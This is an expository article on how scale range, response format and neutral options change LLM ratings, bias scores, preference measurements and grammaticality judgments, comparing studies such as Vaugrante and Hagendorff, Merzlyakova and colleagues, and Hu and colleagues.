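The next table shows how much bias and error changed on average when the researchers varied one choice and kept the others the same.

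| Choice varied | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The model had the largest effect on bias in sentiment ratings. It also had the largest effect on bias in toxicity ratings if we leave out the −3 to 3 scale, because doing so lowers the effect of scale from 0.19 to 0.07. For the error on individual sentences, the scale mattered most in sentiment ratings and the prompt mattered most in toxicity ratings, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff's description of the model as the dominant source of variation does not hold for that error.

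The best model also depended on the set-up. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three models on the 7-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of scale and prompt and ninth in two others. Since the models were all fairly close to the human ratings, small changes could reorder them.

Averaging the ratings of three different models, with any mixture of scales and prompts, reduced the bias by 37 per cent for sentiment and 35 per cent for toxicity. Averaging one model's toxicity ratings over three scales reduced the bias by 25 per cent, but by only 5 per cent without the −3 to 3 scale. So a model's tendency to rate too high or too low seems to persist across ordinary scales.

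### The case for 0 to 5

Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, rate texts from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the same items, 25 from each dataset, on all three scales, using each scale in a separate session about a week or more apart. The students and the models could both use decimals, so the scales differed in range but allowed equally fine judgements.

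| Scale | ICC, people and models | Normalised error | ICC among people | ICC among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The first two columns of results compare the average human score with the average model score. On both measures, the 0-to-5 scale matched human scores best and the 0-to-10 scale worst, but the gaps were small. The normalised errors differed by 0.011, or about a tenth of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. The choice of model mattered more. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC with the human average was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for the small Mistral 7B.

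The poor result for 0 to 10 may have more to do with the people than with the models. On that scale, the models agreed with one another slightly more than on the other two, while the people agreed with one another slightly less. The men's ratings account for much of the drop in agreement between models and people. Moving from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the ICC with the models from 0.839 to 0.751 for the six men, but only from 0.831 to 0.805 for the six women. With groups this small, one or two unusual raters could have produced the difference.

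Random variation is another possible cause. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for Gemini and Llama at four temperatures and concluded that the order of the scales was fairly stable. However, Gemini's ICC on the 0-to-100 scale rose from 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.784 at 1. That change is more than twice the 0.035 gap between its best and worst scales at temperature 1.

The best scale also varied by task. The 0-to-5 scale had the highest ICC for toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness and summaries. The 0-to-100 scale was best for judging how similar two sentences were (0.928, against 0.905 for 0-to-5), and the 0-to-10 scale was best for chatbot answers (0.570 against 0.517). Each result used 25 items, and an ICC of 0.5 from 25 items has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.75. The differences between scales are somewhat more certain than that interval suggests, because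 the scales were compared on the same items, but they are still too uncertain to justify choosing a scale for a particular task.

### Studies of ranking

Some researchers care only whether a model puts texts in the right order. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compares GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of experts, who had used a scale from 1 to 5. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs that the model and the experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

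| Scale given to GPT-4 | One rating at temperature 0 | Average of ten at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With single ratings, the scale from 1 to 10 matched human ratings clearly better than the scale from 1 to 5, and Stureborg and colleagues recommended it. But its advantage disappeared when they averaged ten ratings. Averaging helped on the 5-point scale because it broke ties, as expected scores do. Allowing ratings in steps of a third had the same effect.

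ELITR-Bench, a test from the same year, seemed to show the opposite. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), Thonet and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10 and compared its scores with human ones. GPT-4's scores formed only three groups, which corresponded to human scores of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Thonet and colleagues therefore questioned 5-point and 10-point scales, and *Conversation-as-Data RAG* adopted a scale of 0, 1 and 2 for this reason.

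A model that separates only three levels on a 10-point scale would not necessarily rate as well on a 3-point scale. It may draw the boundaries elsewhere when it has only three options, and a 3-point scale adds large rounding errors. The three-level finding is also about GPT-4, and newer models seem to make finer distinctions. The ten models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested rated sentiment within about a third of a point of the human averages when they used the finer scales.

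In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, Thelwall (2025) studied whether models rank research papers better when they can give fractional scores. One person had scored 2,780 health and life-science articles from 1 to 4, nearly always in whole numbers, using the criteria of a British national research assessment. The open model Gemma 3 27B scored each article ten times from its title and abstract, and Thelwall averaged the scores.

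Scores were slightly closer to the human ranking when the prompt allowed "a value between" the whole numbers, with an average rank correlation of 0.377, compared with 0.348 for whole numbers only. Gemma used 14 to 18 different values instead of two or three, but the chance that its score would change when the same prompt ran again rose from 3 to 29 per cent.

Fractions did not help every model. They made GPT-4.1-mini's ranking worse, and the choice of prompt made little difference to Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek R1 32B. For Gemma, other wording mattered more than fractions. Telling Gemma it was scoring the article "based on the title and abstract" reduced the correlation for whole-number prompts to between 0.17 and 0.23.

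Gemma's correlation rose to 0.373 for whole numbers and 0.387 for fractions when the ten scores came from three or four differently worded prompts instead of one. This reduced the advantage of fractions from 0.029 to 0.014, much as averaging had removed the advantage of the longer scale for GPT-4.

A model can rank articles correctly but score them inaccurately. In Thelwall's example, people score four articles 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a model's average scores are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. The model's ranking matches the human ranking exactly, but its mean absolute error is 0.8 points on a scale that spans only 3 points.

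### Why the studies name different winners

| Study | Scale people used | Measure | Best scale for the model | Worst scale for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 1 to 7 | mean absolute error | 0 to 100 | −3 to 3 |
| Li and colleagues | same as the model | ICC | 0 to 5, with decimals | 0 to 10, with decimals |
| Stureborg and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Kendall's tau, single ratings | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
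| Thelwall (Gemma only) | 1 to 4 | rank correlation | 1 to 4, with fractions | 1 to 4, whole numbers |

These results conflict less than they appear to. In three of the four studies, the best scale allowed finer distinctions than the worst. Li and colleagues allowed decimals on every scale, so their result does not favour coarse ratings, and a whole-number scale from 0 to 5 might have done worse than any scale they tested. Their study shows the effect of range alone, which was small. (The scale from 0 to 20 that looked best for confidence ratings answers another question, since those ratings concern whether the model's own answers are right.)

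The scale that people used also matters. If people keep to one scale while the models' scale changes, as in the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, any difference in how closely the ratings match comes from the models, but if both groups change scale, it can come from the models or the people. Models and people also need to rate by the same criteria. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a published prompt that asked for fluency from 1 to 3, although people had rated it from 1 to 5 under quite different criteria. The mismatch significantly lowered ChatGPT's correlation with the human ratings when the model had to analyse the text before rating it. Because the scale and the criteria both differed, we can't tell how much of the drop the scale caused.

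Two measures can rank the scales differently on the same data. Llama 3.3 70B had its lowest ICC on the 0-to-10 scale (0.728, against 0.744 on the other two scales) but also its smallest normalised error there (0.140, against 0.154 and 0.155). On the 0-to-5 scale, chatbot answers had the lowest ICC of any task but also the smallest error. People probably gave most of those answers similar scores, so even small errors were large compared with the differences between answers.

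### Are the effects small or large?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff describe most differences between designs as small, and report that the models deviated from people by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Jo and colleagues found that changing one element of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range, or 0.6 points on the same 1-to-7 scale. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures the gap between models and people, while the second measures how much scores moved when the scale changed.

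The 0.11 was calculated by averaging the signed errors across sentences, which let positive and negative errors cancel out, and then averaging the absolute values of the resulting biases. The paper's abstract calls it a "mean absolute deviation", which readers could easily mistake for the typical error on one sentence. The typical error was 0.49 points, or 0.08 of the range, and this is the appropriate figure to compare with Jo and colleagues' 0.098. If a model's scores on two scales each differed from the human average by 0.08, and the errors were unrelated, the scores would differ from each other by about 0.12. The two studies used different texts, but their results are compatible.

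A rating method can have low bias and still rate individual sentences inaccurately. TextBlob, an older program that scores sentiment with word lists and rules, had a bias of 0.02 points on the same sentences, smaller than the language models' average of 0.07, but its mean absolute error was 1.46 points, compared with their 0.37. A website could have used TextBlob to find the average sentiment of these sentences, but would have needed a language model to pick out the most negative ones.

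## Can the format change which model looks biased or what it seems to prefer?

If a new format lowers every model's bias score by 10 points, the most biased model is still the most biased. Comparisons between models change only if the format affects the models differently, as it did in a study of gender bias.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 360 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question follows a short story about two people and asks, for instance, which of them is bad at maths. Half of the stories contain the answer, and for the rest the correct response is that nobody can tell.

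In the multiple-choice format, the models chose between the man, the woman and "undetermined", with the options in all six possible orders. In the agreement format, they rated a separate statement about each person, such as "The boy is bad at math", on scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points. In the open format, they answered freely, and a larger model sorted the answers into the three multiple-choice options. Every prompt ran ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

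In one story, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. When asked who was bad at maths, Gemma chose "undetermined" from the list but named the boy in its open answer. It also strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy was bad at maths.

For the stories without an answer, the bias score in the multiple-choice and open formats is

bias = (1 − u) × (2s − 1)

where u is the share of responses that say nobody can tell, and s is the share of the remaining responses that fit the stereotype. Multiplied by 100, the score runs from −100 (always against the stereotype) to +100 (always in line with it).

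| Model | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, agreement | Bias, open | "Can't tell", multiple choice | "Can't tell", open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 | 79.0% | 66.3% |

Mistral was the most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers, while Gemma went from least to most biased. Mistral's lead over Llama in multiple choice is only 0.7 points, far less than the effect of option order. On questions with words such as "man" and "woman" instead of names, Mistral's score ranged from 7.4 to 30.7 depending on the order of the options. But even 7.4 is far above the 0.1 it scored on those questions in the open format, so option order alone doesn't explain the improvement.

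Mistral's score improved in open answers because it named someone far less often. When it did name someone, it stereotyped no less than in multiple choice. Under the formula, dividing its multiple-choice score by the share of responses that named someone gives 0.164 / 0.365, or 0.45, which means that about 72 per cent of those responses fitted the stereotype. The same calculation for open answers gives about 78 per cent, a rough figure because it rests on only about 90 of 3,600 answers. Gemma named someone more often in open answers, but the share of those responses that fitted the stereotype fell from about 76 to 64 per cent.

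Whether Mistral's low open score is reassuring depends on how people will use the model. In ordinary conversation, the model is right to decline to guess. In a program that makes it pick from a list, the multiple-choice score is more relevant.

### When opposite extremes cancel out

Merzlyakova and colleagues rescaled the agreement ratings to run from −1 to +1 and reversed the sign for statements that go against the stereotype, so +1 always means full support for the stereotype. When the story gives no answer, each model's average rating is near zero, which suggests that none of them has much bias. But an average near zero can come from neutral ratings or from extreme ones that cancel out.

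In the invented example below, three models rate two statements about each of two stories on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Neither story contains evidence about who is bad at maths.

| Model | Story 1: girl is bad at maths | Story 1: boy is bad at maths | Story 2: girl is bad at maths | Story 2: boy is bad at maths | Rescaled scores | Average | Share of scores above 0.6 |
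|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0 | 50% |

All three average zero. Model A is neutral throughout, while model B jumps to a firm conclusion in both stories, once with the stereotype and once against it.

Merzlyakova and colleagues also calculated the share of scores above 0.6 to detect such cases. It was 22 per cent for Llama, 24 per cent for Gemma and 35 per cent for Mistral, and they concluded that the near-zero averages hid substantial stereotyping. This doesn't necessarily follow, because model C gets the same results as model B by rejecting both statements in each story, which is a reasonable response to claims without evidence. They acknowledge that strong disagreement may signal uncertainty and that their scoring cannot recognise this. Comparing the two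 ratings within each story would distinguish the two models, since model B's are always 4 points apart and model C's are always the same.

The agreement format can also make a model look more biased. When the story contained the answer, Gemma's score was −0.3 in multiple choice and +0.3 in open answers, but +5.0 on the agreement scales.

Merzlyakova and colleagues point out that these formats differ in the choices they allow as well as in the form of the answer. A model that has to name one person can choose only one, but it can agree or disagree with both statements when it rates them separately. The different results may therefore reflect different decisions rather than one judgement expressed in different ways.

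### Which model answers most like the public?

The same problem affected a comparison of models with public opinion. Merzlyakova and colleagues took 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA, a collection of questions from surveys of Americans, and measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from that of the survey respondents. On their combined measure, 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the maximum distance.

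| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Mistral's answers were closest to the public's in multiple choice and furthest from them on the agreement scales, where Gemma's were closest. All three models' answers looked much more like the public's on the agreement scales than in the other formats.

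Much of that resemblance may come from the calculation. The models rated their agreement with each option separately, and the researchers rescaled the average ratings to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that 45, 30 and 25 per cent of people choose the first, second and third options. A model that always picks the first has a distribution of 100, 0 and 0. If its normalised agreement with the three options is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the rescaled distribution is 40, 33 and 27. This is close to the public's distribution only because middling ratings produce a fairly even spread. Merzlyakova and colleagues likewise caution that the smaller distances do not show a better model of public opinion.

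### Permission not to choose

A neutral option can make an apparent preference disappear. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales, presenting each pair in both orders. It preferred some countries to others on a 4-point scale with no neutral answer, but on a 5-point scale it chose the midpoint, "No preference", for every pair, so every country scored 0.50.

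Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy came largely from the forced choice. The neutral answers rule out a strong preference that GPT-4o would express whenever it could. But they don't show that the forced answers were random, because random answers would tend to average out over many comparisons. The model may have a weak but consistent leaning, or it may have learnt that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to such a question. A consistent leaning, even a weak one, could still matter if someone used the model for decisions that don't allow a tie.

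Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied neutral options in 24 models. They compared the values a model says are important (its stated preferences) with those its decisions favour (its revealed preferences). To measure stated preferences, they asked the model which of two values should take priority, such as privacy or truthfulness. To measure revealed preferences, they had it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 moral dilemmas, where other researchers had identified the values behind each action. They then ranked the same 16 values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

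When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", they gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time on the questions about stated preferences. On the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly chose an action, while Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70 per cent of the time and the Mistral 3 8B models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them.

| Neutral answers allowed for | Match between stated and revealed preferences |
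|---|---|
| neither | varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| stated preferences only | higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| both | near zero or negative for many models |

Noise in the forced answers could explain the second row. A model with no real preference between privacy and respect must still pick one, and that arbitrary pick affects the ranking as much as a strong preference does. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so allowing them removed many of these picks. But the wording probably changed too. The forced-choice condition reproduced an earlier procedure, with questions such as which value is "more important to uphold", while the new prompts asked what should take priority when two values conflict. The new wording is closer to the situation in a dilemma, so it may account for some of the improvement.

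The low correlations in the third row are weak evidence that models act against their stated values. If a model gives neutral answers to 98 per cent of the dilemmas, only 60 decisions remain for ranking 16 values, which is too few for a reliable ranking whatever the model's preferences are.

The format also affected whether more capable models showed a closer match between stated and revealed preferences. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, the correlation between capability and this match was 0.58 when neutral answers were allowed only for stated preferences. The other two conditions showed no clear relationship, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.04.

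### Rating things separately or comparing them

Khan and colleagues also tested whether models favour job applicants from particular cultures. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs of contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the letters. In the comparative format, a model saw both letters and gave its preference on a 5-point scale. In the absolute format, it gave each letter its own rating on a 5-point scale, and the researchers took the difference between the two ratings. They also compared scales of 4, 5 and 6 points.

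| Cultural dimension | Comparative or absolute | 4, 5 or 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | 0.102* | 0.043* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* |
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* |
| Acceptance of unequal power | 0.025 | 0.046* |

An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The first column is based on the difference between two average preferences on a range from −1 to +1, and the second is the standard deviation of the three scales' averages. The formula printed for the first column multiplies each average by its share of the sample, which would halve the difference for groups of equal size. The largest effect, 0.168, could therefore be a shift of either 8 or 17 per cent of the full range, depending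 on whether this weighting was applied.

Comparative ratings varied more, while absolute ratings clustered around no preference. Rounding may partly explain this, because a model that slightly prefers one letter may still have to give both the same whole-number rating.

The number of scale points had a significant effect on five of the six dimensions, but the effects were small. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had a larger effect, on the same measure, for every dimension except indulgence. The 5-point scale was the only one with a midpoint, so some of the effect may come from the neutral option rather than the number of points. These results are averages over five models, and they do not show how often the favoured style changed.

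In personality questionnaires, comparisons can make it harder for a model to give answers that make it look good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of 50 invented people with known scores on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each model answered as each person, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. It either rated 60 statements one at a time from 1 to 7, or saw them in 30 pairs and used a 7-point scale to indicate which statement in each pair was more accurate. The researchers paired statements that sounded similarly desirable.

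The instruction to make a good impression significantly improved all 45 scores (nine models on five traits) when the models rated each quality separately, but significantly changed only 4 when they compared qualities in pairs. A model can rate itself as both kind and tidy when the ratings are separate, but when it has to compare the two, raising one lowers the other.

The contrast between 45 and 4 probably overstates the benefit of pairs somewhat, because the paired version collected half as many answers, which makes the scores noisier and a shift harder to detect. Separate ratings also tended to recover the assigned personalities better under honest instructions, although the correlations for most models stayed above 0.5 with pairs. Okada and colleagues therefore recommend pairs mainly for evaluations where a model may try to look good. Both versions used a 7-point scale, so the difference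 came from whether the model had to weigh one statement against another.

Preferences about money can differ even more between formats. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares yes-or-no votes on a tax with open questions about the highest tax a model would accept. One of Anthropic's Haiku models always voted yes at $3,000 a year, but its median answers to the open questions were between $575 and $1,650. GPT-4o mini voted yes at $3,000 in 87 per cent of cases, but its median maximums were between $400 and $1,200. The votes assumed a lower income than the open questions did, which should have made a yes less likely. Lu and colleagues found the reverse for value statements, where models tended to avoid saying yes. The amounts also varied within the open format. Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high when it was allowed to reason before giving a figure.

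*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that estimate a customer's preferences for flights, flats and hotels. Across six models, the values implied by questions about single items persistently differed from those implied by choices between two priced offers.

### Findings that survived a change of format

In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether their main result depended on forced choice. They had GPT-5.4 play 50 fictional characters in 500 social situations. In each, the character could fake an emotion (surface acting), change how they really felt (deep acting) or openly show what they felt (genuine expression). Saim and Jiang correlated the characters' personality scores with how often they chose each strategy. In a second version, the model rated from 1 to 5 how likely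 it was to use each strategy.

| Personality trait and strategy | Correlation, forced choice | Correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, deep acting | +0.60 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness, genuine expression | −0.57 | −0.52 |
| Emotional stability, deep acting | +0.52 | +0.50 |
| Emotional stability, genuine expression | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| Agreeableness, surface acting | −0.28 | +0.12 |
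| Agreeableness, genuine expression | −0.07 | +0.19 |

All six correlations that were significant with forced choice kept their sign and stayed significant with ratings. Four of the other nine changed sign, including the two for agreeableness in the table.

The negative correlation between conscientiousness and genuine expression was almost as strong with ratings as with forced choice, which rules out the forced-choice format as the only cause. In forced choice, the shares of the three strategies must add up to 100 per cent, so a character who chooses deep acting more often must choose the others less. This could make conscientious characters appear to avoid genuine expression, but ratings have no such constraint. However, Saim and Jiang checked only one model with ratings, and they report the correlations but not whether deep acting was still the most popular strategy.

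*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared formats on a much larger scale, with 35 versions of open models and 5,144 situations. The models rated possible responses to each situation one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote their own. Seventeen versions gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices, and all 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher. The typical version did so in about 73 per cent of pairs, counting tied ratings as half. Ten of the 17 also passed strict tests of consistency across four collections of situations.

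Chetvergov and colleagues also ranked ten basic human values, such as security and achievement, by how strongly each model's answers supported them. The typical rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers and 0.50 between choices and free answers. Some of the drop may be due to measurement, because the software used to detect values found any in only 53 per cent of the free answers. The researchers conclude that a single value profile for each model is not justified.

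Averages can also hide contradictions in individual cases. For one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, then chose a different response in all eight relevant comparisons.

Researchers disagree about whether letting models answer freely changes the results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. It cites Moore and colleagues, who found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions about values, and Kabir and colleagues, who found that a model's apparent cultural alignment became stronger without a fixed list of answers.

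### What makes a result stable?

Results seem to hold up best when the format changes but the question stays the same. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) calculated personality scores for seven models from 30 repeated answers and from token probabilities, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.999. It also measured the same traits in all the models with two self-report versions that asked about different things, one using direct statements and the other asking how the model would act in a scenario. The correlation between those scores averaged −0.07, so a model that scored high on a trait in one version was no more likely than any other to score high in the second.

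The results on gender bias fit this pattern. The number of points on the agreement scale had no systematic effect on the bias scores, but switching between agreement, multiple choice and open answers changed how the models ranked on bias. Likewise, the models in *STONIC* rated and chose from the same written responses, but in their free answers they could raise considerations that those responses did not mention.

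Whether a ranking changes also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models a test of cultural values and found that their ranking was broadly stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale. They used only two-option questions, so this is not evidence about response format, but it shows that large shifts in scores can leave a ranking largely unchanged. The ranking for gender bias was much easier to change because it covered only three models and the top two were 0.7 points apart in multiple choice.

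Weak preferences are also more likely than strong ones to change with the response format. The correlations that changed sign in Saim and Jiang's check were all weak, and the yes-or-no bias Huang measured was concentrated in dilemmas where a model rated both courses of action similarly.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of an assigned persona with that of the prompt's wording and layout. They gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires, using five personas and five equivalent versions of the persona's description, the instructions, the statements and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). On the Big Five questionnaire, answers to two prompts with the same meaning differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or answer symbols usually had more effect than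 rewording the persona or the statement. For many statements, the four kinds of prompt change together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did.

The larger models followed the personas better, but even those with 14 billion parameters failed on some statements. Schwager and colleagues note that their persona descriptions may have contained too little about personality to determine the answers. Okada and colleagues described each person with a list of personality adjectives and recovered the intended traits fairly well in both formats. But they also used much more capable models, so we can't tell whether the descriptions or the models mattered more.

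## Can the answer format mislead us about what a model knows?

When a model answers a question wrongly, researchers often conclude that it lacks the relevant knowledge. This assumes that a model with the knowledge would have answered correctly in the format used. The assumption fails if the format also requires something else, such as knowing what "grammatical" means or having no label bias. Similarly, a right answer is good evidence of knowledge only if a model without that knowledge would probably have answered wrongly.

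Linguists distinguish a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion (performance). A tired person who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" still knows that "keys" takes a plural verb. Researchers disagree about whether this distinction applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) cites Roni Katzir's view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Katzir argues that more time lets a person correct a slip but doesn't help a model. This argument is weaker for current models, which can use extra time to write out their reasoning. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's opposing view that a poor result may come from the way researchers give the task to people and machines.

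### A dispute about English grammar

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT to judge 80 English sentences. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, with five correct and five incorrect sentences for each. Some were hard to read, with one clause nested inside another and a verb missing. Each model answered the prompt "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence.

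The models answered correctly 57 per cent of the time and answered "yes" 75 per cent of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Because half of the sentences were grammatical, the published totals are enough to calculate how often each model answered "yes" to grammatical and to ungrammatical sentences, and from that its sensitivity (how well it told the two kinds apart).

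| Model | Accuracy | Said yes | Yes to grammatical | Yes to ungrammatical | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 |

The least accurate model, davinci3, had the highest sensitivity, so its bias towards answering yes made it look worse than it was. But the bias explains only a small part of its low accuracy, because an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity (0.64) would still be right only 63 per cent of the time.

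Dentella and colleagues also gave the sentences to 80 native speakers, who were much more accurate on the ungrammatical ones and changed their answers to them less often. The models changed their answers about a fifth of the time. Some of that variation probably came from random sampling, since the models ran at their default settings. But sampling did not cause the bias towards yes, because the share of yes answers rose to 85 per cent when the researchers kept only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence. They concluded that the models "have learned neither the relevant rules of grammar" nor what the words mean.

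They anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the task. They argued that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people, nobody could ever refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities. This is a fair point, so critics have to name the extra difficulty in the task and test what happens without it.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, did this in two ways. First, they replaced the question with a comparison of probabilities. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and counted the model as correct if it assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability as a piece of text. Second, they repeated the original test with the prompt that the people had seen. Dentella and colleagues had told the people to press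 C for correct and N for not correct, but had let the models answer freely and then coded the answers as yes or no.

| Test | What the judge sees | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, models | one sentence | free text | 57% correct, 75% yes |
| Original, people | one sentence | C or N | accurate on both kinds of sentence |
| New, probabilities | each sentence of a pair, separately | none | all or nearly all correct on seven of eight phenomena |
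| New, prompt | one sentence | C or N | no yes-bias except in davinci2 |

Nested clauses were the exception among the eight phenomena, with people right only 47 per cent of the time. The lower the probability a model gave a sentence relative to the other sentence in its pair, the less often people called it grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

With the C-or-N prompt, davinci3 lost its yes-bias but stayed close to chance. The format therefore caused the bias, but most of the inaccuracy had other causes. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people with this prompt, but GPT-4 was not in the original study, so we can infer little about the older models from its success. For those models, the argument against the original conclusion depends on the probabilities.

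Some of the disagreement was about the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had classed sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of the people tested accepted them. A model that also accepts them loses marks.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the new test was a different task. People had judged single sentences, while the models only had to favour one sentence of a pair. Fewer than half of the sentences came from the original study. They also argued that if probability reflects grammar, a probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found classified only 60 per cent of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 per cent for davinci3, close to the original results. They also objected to the coding of some answers in the C-or-N test. One model had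 continued a sentence and ended with "John and Karen C", which was counted as a correct "C".

### Why a probability threshold fails

The threshold objection sounds reasonable, but a model with perfect grammar would fail the same test. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this with a simple account of how text comes about. A writer has a message and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. If P(m) is the probability of the message, ε the small chance of an error, and K the number of different errors the writer could make, then approximately

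P(correct sentence) = (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(sentence with one particular error) = ε × (1 − ε) × P(m) / K

If we ignore the small chance that a sentence came from some other message, the correct sentence in a minimal pair is K/ε times as probable as the incorrect one, because both express nearly the same message and P(m) cancels. Between unrelated sentences, P(m) can differ by far more than a factor of K/ε.

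If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the factor is 1,000. Here are two invented messages, one common and one rare:

| Message | P(m) | Correct sentence | Sentence with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Rare | 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

Comparing the sentences within each pair gives the right answer for both pairs. But the incorrect sentence about the common message is 100 times as probable as the correct sentence about the rare one, so no probability threshold can classify all four sentences correctly. In a real example, the old model GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

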